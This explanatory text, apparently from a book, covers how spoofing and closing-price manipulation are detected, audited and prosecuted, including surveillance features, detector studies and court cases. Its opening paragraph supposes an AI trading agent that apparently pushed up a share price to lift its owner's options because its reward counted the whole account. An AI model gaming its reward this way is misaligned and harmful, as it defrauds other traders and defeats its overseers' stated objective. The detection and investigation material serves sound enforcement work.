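The agent with a five-minute nominal objective overpaid for shares before its owner's options expired. If the tool log shows that it fetched the options position just before it started buying, it had the information connecting the purchases to the options, but this doesn't prove that the information influenced the purchases. The scoring code might be more revealing. If it rewarded the agent for the marked value of the whole account at the close, the reward included the options gain, and the five-minute figure in the design document was wrong.

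Memory is the easiest of these records to lose. An agent that rewrites its own notes may erase the relevant entry before anyone asks for it, so a copy made on the day of the trades is much more useful than one made a month later.

Rejected orders are easy to overlook because they never reach the book. An agent might try to display 300 contracts, exceed a limit of 100 per order, and send six orders of 50 a moment later. The book would contain only the six. CME Group's *Execution Report* specification includes the exchange's rejection messages in the firm's audit trail, but an order that the firm's own controls block never reaches the exchange, so only the firm can supply a record of it.

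With retail agents, these records are likely to be scattered. The broker has the orders and any record of the customer approving them. The customer or an outside software company may have the agent's instructions and memory, while the model's developer knows which version was running. An investigator may need to request records from all of them quickly, since they may not keep logs for long. EU rules require investment firms to record material changes to their trading software, including who made and approved each one, but it is unclear whether an edited prompt or a new memory entry counts as a material change. The investigator also needs any reasoning the agent wrote down, although it may not accurately explain why the agent acted.

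### Auditing the system that ran

An investigator has good reason to refuse a design document offered in place of these records, because it may not match the code. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents built on large language models. They rated each paper on its safeguards, then checked the released code for the seven designs that had any. Four of the seven releases lacked a component that the paper or documentation described, such as QuantAgent's risk agent. Ratings based on the code matched ratings based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases, and were sometimes higher and sometimes lower in the rest.

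These are research prototypes, and a regulated firm's documents probably match its code more closely. The ratings also concern robustness and security, not manipulation. Still, an auditor who had read only the QuantAgent paper would have thought the system had a risk check that the released version lacked.

Reading the code would not have been enough either. Wang and Saxena found that none of the seven releases could execute orders, so anyone who wanted to trade with one would have to write that part. The added code would decide how to split an order, when to cancel it and what to do after a rejection, the details that matter most in a spoofing case. The releases also didn't enforce a position limit outside the language model, so unless the deployer added one, there would be no log of orders blocked by such a limit.

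The auditor therefore needs a runnable copy of the deployed system, with the exact code, settings, instructions and model version that were in use on the day. The auditor should also compare the agent's own log with the exchange's record. If the exchange received 43 orders from the agent and the log contains only 40, the log is incomplete, and the absence of a logged query about the options proves very little.

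## Turning order records into alerts

Nobody collects source code and position records for every trade, so an investigation often starts with an alert, a signal from a surveillance system that a pattern needs review. The system groups order messages into episodes, calculates features of each episode, compares those features with a rule or model, and ranks the results. A person then reviews each alert and closes or escalates it. Most alerts concern legitimate trading, even when the system is fairly accurate.

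### From messages to episodes

An exchange's raw file records each event as a separate message, such as an order arriving, its owner reducing it, or part of it filling. The system joins the messages that belong to each order, then groups orders into episodes. An episode usually contains everything one trader did in one instrument within a set time, with buy and sell orders kept apart.

Grouping affects every later step. Suppose a rule flags sell orders larger than the rest of the visible supply, which was 80 contracts in the earlier example. A single order for 300 meets that test, but six orders for 50 each meet it only if the system adds them together first. *Layered Orders* (2022), by the consulting firm CRA, sorts alleged spoof orders into the same two types, large and layered.

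The right time window depends on the form of manipulation. A minute is enough to detect the 300-contract sequence, but detecting the customer who bought calls on Monday and pushed up the share price on Friday would require a week-long window covering both the calls and the share. Long windows also include unrelated trades. An agent's nominal period is a poor guide to the window's length because the second leg of the manipulation may fall outside that period.

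### Six features

The first four values in this table come from the trader who displayed 300 contracts and bought 10, assuming the trader cancelled 0.4 seconds after the purchase. The last two come from the call holder, assuming the whole market traded 10,000 shares in the final five minutes.

| Feature | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Size relative to the visible book | Quantity displayed ÷ other traders' visible quantity on that side | 300 ÷ 80 = 3.75 |
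| Share cancelled | Quantity cancelled ÷ quantity entered | 300 ÷ 300 = 100% |
| Cancellation delay | Time of cancellation − time of the opposite-side fill | 0.4 seconds |
| Displayed against executed quantity | (*D* − *E*) ÷ (*D* + *E*) | 290 ÷ 310 = 0.94 |
| Share of volume near the close | Trader's volume in the closing window ÷ all volume in it | 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 40% |
| Change in value of related positions | Sum of holding × (price after − price before) | 10,000 × 0.50 = 5,000 |

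*D* is the quantity displayed on one side of the book and *E* is the quantity executed on the other. The measure is close to 1 when a trader displays a large quantity and executes a small one on the opposite side.

None of these features is strong evidence alone. Cornerstone Research's *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024) warns that a cancelled order does not indicate spoofing without substantially more information. Even the four order features together can mislead. For example, a market maker with a surplus might display 120 contracts for sale, buy 10 through an ordinary bid, and cancel the 120 when a related price moves. The relative size would be 1.5, the share cancelled would be 100%, the displayed-against-executed measure would be 0.85, and the delay could easily be 0.4 seconds.

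Comparing many similar episodes helps to separate the two traders. If the market maker's large orders fill at least partly in 30 of 100 episodes, and the other trader's do so in only one, the other trader's record is much harder to explain as ordinary quoting.

For the close, it helps to compare a trader's share of volume with its share earlier in the day. A pension fund that accounts for 35% of trading all afternoon and 40% in the last five minutes has barely changed its behaviour, whereas the call holder went from nothing to 40%.

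The change in related positions is positive for the call holder and negative for a bank hedging calls it has sold. Before expiry, the system can estimate the change using the option's delta, which is how much the option's price moves when the underlying moves by one. With a delta of 0.5, the same rise would add about 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.50 = 2,500 to the position's value. However, the formula attributes the whole price change to the trader, even if the share rose because of news.

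FINRA calls conduct like the call holder's "mini-manipulation". According to Markets Media's *Finra taps AI to stop mini manipulation*, FINRA uncovered few violations for years, then received more alerts after it rebuilt its surveillance systems. It also found variants, such as traders who layered share orders to get a favourable price on an option. Those share orders never trade, so a system that calculates price impact only from the trader's completed share trades would miss this variant.

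### Fixed rules and statistical baselines

A fixed rule combines features with thresholds that a person has chosen. It might raise an alert when the relative size exceeds 1, the trader cancels more than 90%, and the cancellation follows an opposite-side fill within two seconds. A reviewer can see why the alert appeared. But a trader who learns the rule can evade it by waiting three seconds to cancel, and a size threshold that suits a thin market may be useless in a busy one.

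Statistical baselines adapt to the market. A simple one uses the score *z* = (*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*, where *x* is the feature's value, *μ* is its average for that instrument and time of day, and *σ* is its standard deviation, or how much it normally varies. If large orders in a contract average 0.5 times the visible book with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 300-contract display is 6.5 standard deviations above average. Comparing traders only with their own past is risky, because someone who spoofs every day will look normal.

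A baseline for closing prices can draw on known cases. In *Measuring closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2007) collected manipulation cases by hand and found that returns, trading activity and the gap between bid and ask all increased at the end of the day, and that prices reversed the next morning. They used these effects to build an index of the probability and intensity of manipulation, which they suggested, in the version published in 2011, using in markets and periods with little prosecution data. The call holder's share fits the pattern, since it fell back the next Monday. The reversal is informative, but it comes after the options have paid out.

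Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, started from the spoofer's incentives. In their opening example, a trader wants to buy two shares, with one on offer at 10 and another at 11. Buying now costs 21. Waiting costs 19 if prices fall by one and 23 if they rise by one, which averages 21 if both are equally likely. If a fake sell order cuts the chance of a rise to 40%, the average cost of waiting falls to 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 23 = 20.6. But the fake order might fill, and buying that share back would cost one more on average than the sale brought in. If *q* is the probability of that fill, the average total cost is 20.6 + *q*, so spoofing pays only if *q* is below 0.4.

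Since this risk gives spoofers a reason to stay away from the best price, Tao and colleagues measured the balance of the book at several depths:

*i* = Σ *w*ₖ*b*ₖ ÷ Σ *w*ₖ(*b*ₖ + *a*ₖ)

Here *b*ₖ and *a*ₖ are the quantities that buyers want and sellers offer *k* price steps from the best price, and *w*ₖ is the weight given to that depth. In the futures example, buyers want 80 contracts and sellers offer 80, so *i* is 0.5 with equal weights. If sellers offer another 300, *i* falls to 80 ÷ 460, or about 0.17.

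The study fitted this model to ten shares traded on Canada's TMX exchanges from 5 to 9 June 2017. Quantities away from the best price generally had more influence on later prices than quantities at the best price. For each market order, the detector looked at the balance of the book before and after. A spoofer's fake orders would distort the balance beforehand and disappear afterwards. Given the balances after each of roughly the last 100 market orders, the detector then tested whether the balances before them looked more like ordinary trading or the model's prediction for spoofing.

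The study raised few flags except on one share, TD. The model indicated that spoofing TD would mostly have been unprofitable, which left only one significant flag. Nobody had labelled the data, so the study could not measure detection or false alert rates. It also assumed that the long-run data were free of spoofing. Because the measure describes the whole order book, a flag can identify a suspicious period but not which trader to suspect.

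### Learned detectors

A learned detector learns from examples how to combine features. It can capture patterns that are hard to write as thresholds, but its results depend heavily on where the examples came from.

In *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model*, Tuccella, Nadler and Şerban (2021) set out to warn small investors while a suspected spoof was still under way. They collected cryptocurrency order books from exchanges including Bitfinex and Kraken between November 2019 and May 2020. They labelled a cancelled order as a suspected spoof if its size relative to the top 25 price levels, its closeness to the best price and the rise in price volatility all met set thresholds. They then trained a recurrent neural network on sequences of 200 order book updates. This kind of network reads a sequence in order and retains information from earlier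 steps. They removed the last two seconds before each label so that the network had to predict the event.

The network averaged 68% accuracy when trained on one of four data samples and tested on all four. Training on all four together raised this to 75%. Accuracy gives equal weight to manipulated and normal sequences, so random guessing would score 50%. The false alert rate averaged 35% but ranged from 14% to 68%, and the network missed 16% of labelled events on average.

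The 14% figure comes from the best sample, whose test set had 29 labelled events among about 1,500 sequences. The network caught 90% of them, or about 26, and raised roughly 200 false alerts, so about one alert in nine was correct. In the sample with the 68% rate, only about one alert in 75 was correct.

The labels are a bigger problem than the accuracy. None of the three thresholds requires a second leg, in which the trader buys or sells on the other side. An honest trader who cancelled a large order during a volatile minute could meet all three. The network was learning to predict when the thresholds would be met, which is useful for speed but doesn't show that it could recognise manipulation.

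*Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Kularatnam and Stathaki, 2024) also used a labelling algorithm to create its examples, from five US-listed instruments on five exchanges. The network reached 91% accuracy at separating only buy-side from sell-side spoofing. Adding neutral sequences lowered accuracy to 86% but cut the F1 score from 80% to 46%. F1 combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with precision, the share of its alerts that are right. A surveillance system faces the harder task because nearly all the activity it monitors is neutral.

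### A test against dates in an enforcement order

*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) had better labels, from SEBI's interim order on trading in options on BANKNIFTY, an index of Indian bank shares. The order lists 18 days of alleged manipulation. It attributes 15 to pushing the index one way and then letting it reverse, and three to sustained pressure near the close.

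The study used one-minute prices. Its main feature was the speed at which an option's delta changed:

*v* = |(smoothed delta now − smoothed delta one observation earlier) ÷ minutes elapsed|

A rapid push and reversal produces two spikes in *v*, even if the index never reaches an unusual level. The other inputs were the option's price and its implied volatility, which is the amount of future price movement inferred from the option's price.

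The researchers trained their detectors on data from 2022, which contained none of the dates on SEBI's list. They set the alert thresholds using 2023, which contained eight, and fixed them before testing on 2024. The test year had 209 trading days, ten of them on the list. The best results came from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary data. A poor reconstruction therefore suggests something unusual. The table shows four of the seven detectors.

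| Detector | SEBI dates found, out of 10 | Days with alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 | 41 | 24.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | 9 | 42 | 21.4% |
| Isolation forest | 8 | 31 | 25.8% |
| Autoencoder with separate models for calm and volatile markets | 7 | 26 | 26.9% |

Picking 41 days at random would have found about two of SEBI's ten, so the autoencoder did much better than chance. But it also flagged 31 of the 199 other days, a false alert rate of nearly 16% if there was no manipulation on any of them. Separate models for calm and volatile markets produced fewer alerts but missed three of SEBI's dates.

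Errors were more common on the two test days that SEBI attributed to marking the close. This is unsurprising because the main feature detects a quick push and reversal, and those days had none.

Some of the 31 extra alerts may have been real manipulation that SEBI did not list. Chen and Hybinette used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs, and found almost the same breakdown for the extra alerts as for SEBI's dates. They consider this consistent with incomplete labels. The evidence is weak because the same detector selected both groups of days using only three inputs, so volatile days without manipulation that passed its threshold might have had a similar breakdown.

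The researchers also applied the idea to thinly traded US shares in *SEC v. Patel*, a 2026 case in which the SEC alleges more than a thousand episodes of rapid buying and selling. The speed of the price change, which had been useful in India, did not work for these shares, but a score based on the shape of the rise and fall did. The score ranked a randomly chosen day from the SEC's list above a randomly chosen other day 91% of the time for one share and 81% for another, compared with 50% by chance.

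These detectors use market-wide prices to rank days, so even after a correct alert, the investigator still has to find out who was trading and what positions they held.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a system examines 1,000,000 trading episodes, of which 100 are manipulative. It raises an alert for 90% of the manipulative episodes and 1% of the legitimate ones (its false alert rate).

| | Episodes | Alerts |
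|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 100 | 90 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are right, or 0.9%. The false alert rate sounds low, but it applies to almost a million legitimate episodes. The general formula is:

precision = *dp* ÷ [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of episodes that are manipulative, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alert rate. If each review took ten minutes, this batch would occupy one person for about 210 eight-hour days. To make half the alerts right without catching fewer manipulators, the system would need a false alert rate of about 0.009%, roughly one in 11,000.

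Manipulation is probably much more common at the close than in that example. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's *Stock price manipulation* (2014) estimated that about 1% of closing prices are manipulated. With *p* at 1% and the same detection and false alert rates, 48% of alerts would be right. The paper also found that a significant proportion of manipulation falls on the last day of a month or quarter, so an alert on those days deserves more attention than the same alert mid-month.

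SEBI's dates made up almost 5% of the BANKNIFTY test days. If manipulation had occurred on one day in 1,000, the formula shows that a detector with the same error rates would have had a precision of about 0.6%.

A second check can help if it uses different information. Suppose the system looks up related positions for all 10,089 alerts, and this check keeps 80% of the manipulative episodes and only 2% of the legitimate ones. That leaves 72 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so precision rises to 26%, but the system misses 18 more manipulative episodes. If the second check were another measure of order size, many of the false alerts would pass both checks, and precision would improve much less.

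### Scarce labels and the people who were caught

Real order data do not come with labels for manipulation, so *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) validates its detector on synthetic spoofing orders before applying it to the original data. Researchers can then count the detector's errors exactly, but only for the kinds of spoofing they simulated.

Enforcement cases are more realistic, but they are not a random sample. Suppose there are 1,000 manipulative episodes, half of them crude and half subtle, and regulators catch 10% of the crude ones and 1% of the subtle ones. The labelled set then contains 50 crude episodes and 5 subtle ones, so a detector trained on it learns mostly about crude manipulation. The other 945 episodes stay in the data labelled as legitimate trading, so training penalises the detector for flagging them. Testing has the same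 problem, because a correct alert on an uncaught episode counts as a false positive.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš concluded that authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of closing-price manipulation, and that regulators' budgets strongly affect both manipulation and its detection. A detector trained on past cases may therefore partly learn which manipulation regulators had the budget to find. This bias could be severe for AI agents if they find ways of moving prices that no prosecuted human used.

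Reviewing a random sample of episodes that raised no alert would reveal some of what a system misses, but manipulation is rare enough that the sample would have to be large. At the rate in the million-episode example, a reviewer would have to examine about 10,000 random episodes to expect a single manipulative one, and about 100,000 to expect one that the system had missed. Sampling episodes just below the alert threshold takes less work, but it won't find manipulation that the features don't measure at all.

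### Ranking, review and escalation

Reviewers cannot give every alert equal time, so the order in which they see the alerts matters. A simple ranking uses the detector's score, perhaps adjusted for the money involved. Kularatnam and Stathaki propose having experts label some of the suspicious sequences, then ranking new alerts by their similarity to those examples. This would use scarce expert time well, but new forms of manipulation might rank at the bottom because they resemble nothing the experts have labelled.

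The reviewer replays the order book around the alert and looks for an innocent explanation. A related price may have moved just before the cancellation, the trader may have been hedging, or similar large orders may often fill on other days. A reviewer at a broker can also ask the customer or the trading desk, although asking may warn a suspect.

A reviewer who finds a convincing explanation closes the alert and records the reason. Otherwise, the alert goes to a more senior reviewer or an investigator. A British or EU broker that reasonably suspects manipulation at this point must report it. An exchange may open a disciplinary inquiry, and a regulator may ask other firms for positions and messages.

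The *Spotlight Review* (2020) from FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, described traditional alert systems as "rudimentary" and said that only a small number of their many alerts became suspicious transaction and order reports. The base-rate calculation would predict this, but hurried reviews could also be part of the reason. A firm that trains its next detector on closed alerts should be careful, since an alert closed after a hurried review is a poor example of legitimate trading.

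### Regulators' own use of AI

Regulators are adopting AI for surveillance, although much of what they have announced concerns plans or broad uses. In autumn 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig told a Washington audience that the agency was building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. The system had no track record to assess at that point.

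On 4 December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications. These tools could help to show a motive, but they would not replace a detector that works on order patterns.

FINRA has used machine learning on order patterns for longer. WatersTechnology's *Finra to Expand Use of Machine Learning for Market Surveillance* reported that FINRA already identified spoofing and layering this way. Steve Randich, then FINRA's chief information officer, wanted AI to handle the easier cases so that staff could concentrate on complex ones. If that division works, staff will probably still be handling cross-product cases after AI has taken over simple spoofing.

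Zhao's thesis, *Machine learning approaches for market manipulation detection in surveillance systems*, written in collaboration with the French markets regulator, the AMF, makes a more direct comparison. Using historical orders and layering cases that the AMF had documented, Zhao found that models built for particular cases outperformed existing rule-based algorithms. Zhao did not regard this as a solution for a whole market, which would also need better ways to combine rules, evaluate detectors and fit them into existing surveillance systems.

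## How spoofing cases were proved

In mid-2011 one trader set off hundreds of alerts a day in crude oil futures on the European arm of Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). Alan Jukes, a surveillance analyst, had built the alert tool, according to WatersTechnology's *Market Cops Dust for Fingerprints in Modern Spoofing Cases*. The description fits Michael Coscia, whose orders made up 96% of cancellations in ICE's Brent crude futures during the two months he ran a custom trading program there. In 2015 a Chicago jury found Coscia guilty of spoofing and commodities fraud.

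The cancellations could not show by themselves what Coscia had intended when he placed the orders.

### Coscia's program

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Chicago, upheld Coscia's conviction. The court described one round of trading in copper futures on CME, where one tick, the smallest possible price change, was 5. Coscia's program first offered five contracts for sale at 32755, a little above the market. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, so that demand seemed to climb towards the offer, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts at 32750 and offered 184 for sale, first at 32770 and then at 32765. The bid filled, and the program cancelled the large orders.

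The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained one tick on five contracts. Over ten weeks from August 2011 the program repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

The strongest statistics against Coscia compared his small orders with his large ones. On CME, 35.61% of his small orders filled and 0.08% of his large ones did, so a small order was about 445 times as likely to fill. On ICE, the figures were about 52% and 0.5%. ICE's compliance director, John Redman, testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Some gap is natural because large orders are harder to fill, but if Coscia had been cancelling only because prices moved quickly, he should have cancelled many more of his small orders too.

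The evidence against Michael Coscia included comparisons with other traders. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, against 65% of those of other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other participants the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

Prosecutors also had the man who wrote the software. Jeremiah Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The program cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

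- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds;
- the small order had filled completely;
- a large order had begun to fill.

Together these rules left almost no way for a large order to trade in full. The program cancelled the order after a set time if nobody traded against it, and withdrew the rest if somebody traded against part of it. Coscia had set no similar rules for the small orders.

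His explanations did not help his defense. In a deposition for the CFTC, he said he had noticed that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other. Asked why only the large orders had these protections, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that cancelling reduced his risk, which was common sense. The large orders did at times expose him to as much as $50 million. But avoiding that exposure is a reason not to place the orders at all, unless displaying them has some other benefit.

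Traders at other firms described the effect. A researcher at the trading firm Citadel said the firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and a witness from Teza Technologies said he had lost $10,000 in an hour. This testimony mattered mainly to the fraud charges. The judge sentenced Coscia to three years in prison.

### The answers on appeal

Coscia argued that the law was too vague to enforce. Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks, which he took to refer to a trade definition that did not exist, and the CFTC had issued no rule defining it when he was trading. The Seventh Circuit replied that the statute defines the term itself, in the parentheses after the word.

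He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and argued that prosecutors could therefore charge almost any of them. The court replied that a person whose conduct clearly falls within a law cannot object that it might be vague for somebody else, and that the intent requirement limits whom prosecutors can charge.

The more difficult argument was that many legitimate orders come with instructions to cancel. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled unless it executes in full immediately. The court said that such orders are designed to trade if certain conditions are met, while Coscia had intended all along to cancel his large orders. An investigator can check whether there is any ordinary situation in which the program leaves the order in place until it trades. Coscia's program had none, although a few of his large orders filled before the cancellation took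 effect.

His main defence was that the orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them and thousands of trades did result. The court said he had confused "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". The court also distinguished an earlier prosecution of propane traders, which had failed because those traders were willing to go through with every bid.

The appeal judges asked only whether a rational jury could have convicted on the evidence as a whole, and said that no single item had to prove spoofing by itself. Their decision therefore doesn't establish that a low fill rate would be enough to convict without the evidence from the program and its author.

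### Sarao's program and the warnings he received

Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, became the second person convicted of criminal spoofing in US futures when he pleaded guilty in November 2016, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the evidence against him, which US authorities had described in complaints filed in 2015.

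Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index, asked in 2009 for software that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. His program placed four to six large sell orders one price step apart and moved them with the market to keep them at least three steps from the best offer. Coscia's large orders avoided trades by being cancelled quickly, so a detector that looked only for orders lasting under a second would have found them. It would have missed Sarao's orders, which could stay visible for much longer because they were kept away from the best offer.

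CME began questioning Sarao about his orders in 2009, and in 2010 reminded him that orders had to be genuine. He told his broker that he had phoned the exchange and responded with an insult. Warnings like these make it hard for a trader to claim later that nobody had explained the rule, though they do not prove what the trader intended with any particular order. Such cases can develop slowly, and the authorities did not arrest Sarao until April 2015. His guilty plea did not establish that he had caused the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

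### The JPMorgan metals desk

JPMorgan's precious metals traders entered their orders by hand, so there was no code specifying when an order would be cancelled. Prosecutors relied on the number of episodes, the traders' chats and the testimony of former colleagues. John Edmonds, a former trader on the desk, pleaded guilty in 2018 and admitted learning the technique from more senior traders and using it hundreds of times. Order records could not show that one trader had taught the technique to another, even if they showed the same pattern recurring.

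In August 2022 a jury convicted Michael Nowak, who ran the J.P. Morgan desk, and Gregg Smith, one of its traders. The Justice Department's *Former J.P. Morgan Traders Convicted of Fraud, Attempted Price Manipulation, and Spoofing* describes conduct spanning thousands of trading sequences over more than eight years. Banking Dive reported that the jury acquitted Jeffrey Ruffo, a sales executive on the desk, and cleared all three men of racketeering. The bank had agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million. Another jury convicted a third trader, Christopher Jordan, of wire fraud.

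On appeal, the three traders argued that spoofing was not fraud. They said a spoofer distorts supply and demand but does not lie about the price or the contract. The people they traded with had therefore received "exactly what they paid for", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Former JPMorgan Traders’ Spoofing Convictions Affirmed on Appeal* (2025). This argument could succeed even if the traders had intended to cancel every large order.

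On 20 August 2025, the Seventh Circuit upheld all three convictions in *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025), holding that fraud does not require a false statement about an essential part of the bargain. According to *7th Circ. Backs JPMorgan Traders' Fraud, Spoofing Convictions* (Bott, 2025), the court found "ample evidence" for the verdicts, and a recent Supreme Court decision had already undermined one of the traders' key arguments. In *United States v. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley* (2022), the same court had upheld the fraud convictions of two other metals traders who placed spoof orders by hand.

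Jordan's defence was narrower in that he admitted spoofing but denied criminal intent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Seventh Circuit upholds convictions of former precious metal traders* (2025). A trader with this defence would want the judge to instruct the jury that honest belief is a defence to fraud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the Seventh Circuit's decision as making a refusal to give that instruction almost impossible to challenge on appeal.

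### Why Flotron was acquitted

Andre Flotron, a former metals trader at the Swiss bank UBS, won the first acquittal in a spoofing case in April 2018. Rubin (2018) reported that a judge had already thrown out six other charges, leaving one count of conspiracy to commit commodities fraud. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Flotron had agreed with someone else to commit fraud.

The evidence was similar to that in the JPMorgan case. The jury saw chats and several hundred examples of a small order followed by a large opposing order and a cancellation. A prosecutor told the jurors that "the pattern speaks for itself." Two former colleagues, Mike Chan and Sergio Soler, also testified in exchange for agreements not to prosecute them.

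Flotron's lawyer called this "prosecution by statistics". He said the government had selected a few hundred trades from hundreds of thousands and presented them without context. A defence expert found that Chan, the government's witness, had cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate. The prosecutor compared Flotron's ordinary trading to days when a robber walks into a bank and doesn't rob it. Honest trades do not excuse dishonest ones, but jurors also needed to know how often Flotron had placed similar large orders and let them trade.

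The jury acquitted Flotron after a few hours. Jurors do not give reasons, but the weakness of the conspiracy case may have mattered more than the statistics. Prosecutors never asked the two colleagues whether they had conspired with Flotron, according to *Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial* (Histed, Martinez and Bond, 2018). Histed had supervised the Coscia indictment before moving to private practice, and he and his co-authors thought it highly doubtful that the government could win a trial on trading patterns alone. The law firm Perkins Coie counted two losses in the Justice Department's first three spoofing trials, Flotron and the case against the programmer Jitesh Thakkar.

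### The Mizuho traders in London

A British tribunal accepted a case built mainly on patterns. Diego Urra, Jorge Lopez Gonzalez and Poojan Sheth worked on the European government bond desk at Mizuho International. The desk quoted clients prices for Italian government bonds and hedged with futures on the Eurex exchange (Clifford Chance, 2025). The FCA alleged that on 233 occasions in June and July 2016 the traders displayed orders for at least 200 contracts to help smaller orders fill on the other side of the order book.

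The Upper Tribunal's *Lopez Gonzalez, Sheth and Urra v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) covers 341 large orders, grouped into 233 episodes. The FCA relied on the orders' size, their distance from the best price and how soon the traders cancelled them. Of the episodes, 119 each involved only one trader's orders. The other 114 each involved orders from at least two traders, so a surveillance system that examined each trader separately could have missed the connection.

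The traders accepted the order data but disputed the purpose of the orders. Urra and Sheth said they had been pursuing an "Information Discovery Strategy", using large orders to learn about the market. Lopez described an "Anticipatory Hedging Strategy", placing orders to prepare for client business. All three said they had been willing to trade. The tribunal rejected both explanations after considering whether each strategy was plausible, whether the trader had really followed it, and how he had traded outside the chosen episodes.

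The Risk.net article *Tribunal upholds spoofing decision despite no ‘smoking gun’* notes that there was no direct evidence of collusion. The standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, which is lower than in Flotron's trial and probably helped the FCA. The traders' purpose still mattered because the FCA wanted to ban them for dishonesty. The tribunal found that all three had acted deliberately and dishonestly.

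The tribunal upheld the bans but reduced Urra's fine from £395,500 to £223,400 and Sheth's from £100,000 to £57,600. Lopez's stayed at £100,000. The hearing took place more than eight years after the trades, and the traders complained that information they had used at the time no longer existed. The law firm Linklaters thinks the decision could affect how individual traders record their strategies. A note written by a trader before placing an order would be much better evidence than an explanation given years later.

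### Cases and charging decisions since 2025

One recent case involved very small orders. The SEC (2026) alleged that Mingran Wang, a Californian day trader and fund manager, manipulated more than 150 thinly traded US certificates representing foreign shares. According to the complaint, on 23 January 2023 he placed nine sell orders in the certificates of the Japanese company Mabuchi Motor, each for 100 shares, and cancelled the first eight within seconds. The best offer fell from $7.38 to about $7.04 in under half a minute. Wang then bought 4,400 shares at about $6.87 through another broker, using his wife's account. He reversed the method the next day and made roughly $1,270.

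Wang's false orders were far smaller than the real trades, whereas Coscia's false orders were his large ones. The displayed-against-executed measure is close to 1 in a typical spoofing episode. Calculated with the largest quantity Wang displayed at one time, it would be (100 − 4,400) ÷ (100 + 4,400), or about −0.96. Each broker also saw only one leg.

The evidence of Wang's purpose was unusually direct. In his private notes, he wrote that the "most important thing is to hide", proposed varying trade sizes and holding times, and listed excuses to use if anybody asked about the trades. He told investigators who searched his home that he had tried to "walk the price up". According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Wang pleaded guilty in June 2026 to a criminal charge covering more than 3,000 instances. The firm took the case as a sign that spoofing remains a priority for both the Justice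 Department and the SEC.

In September 2025 the Justice Department declined to charge a large financial institution where two traders had placed more than 1,000 spoof orders in US Treasury bonds and related futures. Patomak reports that the firm had disclosed the conduct itself, cooperated and improved its controls. It still had to give up $1.96 million and pay victims $3.6 million. *CFTC Fines Trader $200K For Treasury Futures Spoofing* (Price, 2026) reports that the CFTC reached a civil settlement with a trader in May 2026 over spoofing in Treasury futures.

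### Which defences worked

| Case | Main evidence of purpose | Defence's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Cancellation rules, programmer's testimony, fill rates by order size | Fast traders cancel most orders, and his could have filled | Failed |
| Sarao | Custom program, requests for software, exchange warnings | The orders were open to anyone who wanted to trade | Not tested, guilty plea |
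| JPMorgan desk | Chats, former colleagues, thousands of episodes | Counterparties got the contracts they paid for | Failed for the three traders |
| Flotron | Chats, two former colleagues, several hundred episodes | The episodes were not typical, and nobody described an agreement | Acquitted |
| Mizuho traders | 233 episodes, with large orders far from the best price | The large orders served legitimate strategies | Failed |
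| Wang | Private notes, admission, linked accounts | The trades were a response to news, an excuse prepared in his notes | Not tested, guilty plea |

Coscia's defense that most orders end in cancellation failed because prosecutors had better evidence than the overall cancellation rate. They could show that his large orders behaved differently from his small ones and from other traders' large orders. The defense would be stronger for a trader whose large and small orders filled at similar rates.

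Willingness to trade has succeeded as a defence to price manipulation in the propane and DRW cases. It is less useful against a spoofing charge because a trader can place an order that anyone could accept while intending to cancel it.

Only the complaint that episodes had been chosen selectively was raised in a case that ended in acquittal, and investigators can do a lot to answer it in advance. Suppose a trader displayed a large order opposite a small one 1,000 times. If investigators present only 300 occasions when the trader cancelled the large order after the small one filled, the court learns nothing about the other 700. The trader might have cancelled the large order in 690 of those, or let it trade in 400. Investigators should therefore choose episodes by a rule that does not depend on how the large order ended, then report all 1,000.

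### The evidence that came from people

Park testified about when Coscia's program cancelled orders, which another expert could have worked out from the code. He also testified that Coscia had asked for a decoy, which only someone who had heard the request could report. Sarao made a similar request, for a function that cancelled orders near the market, but he put it in writing.

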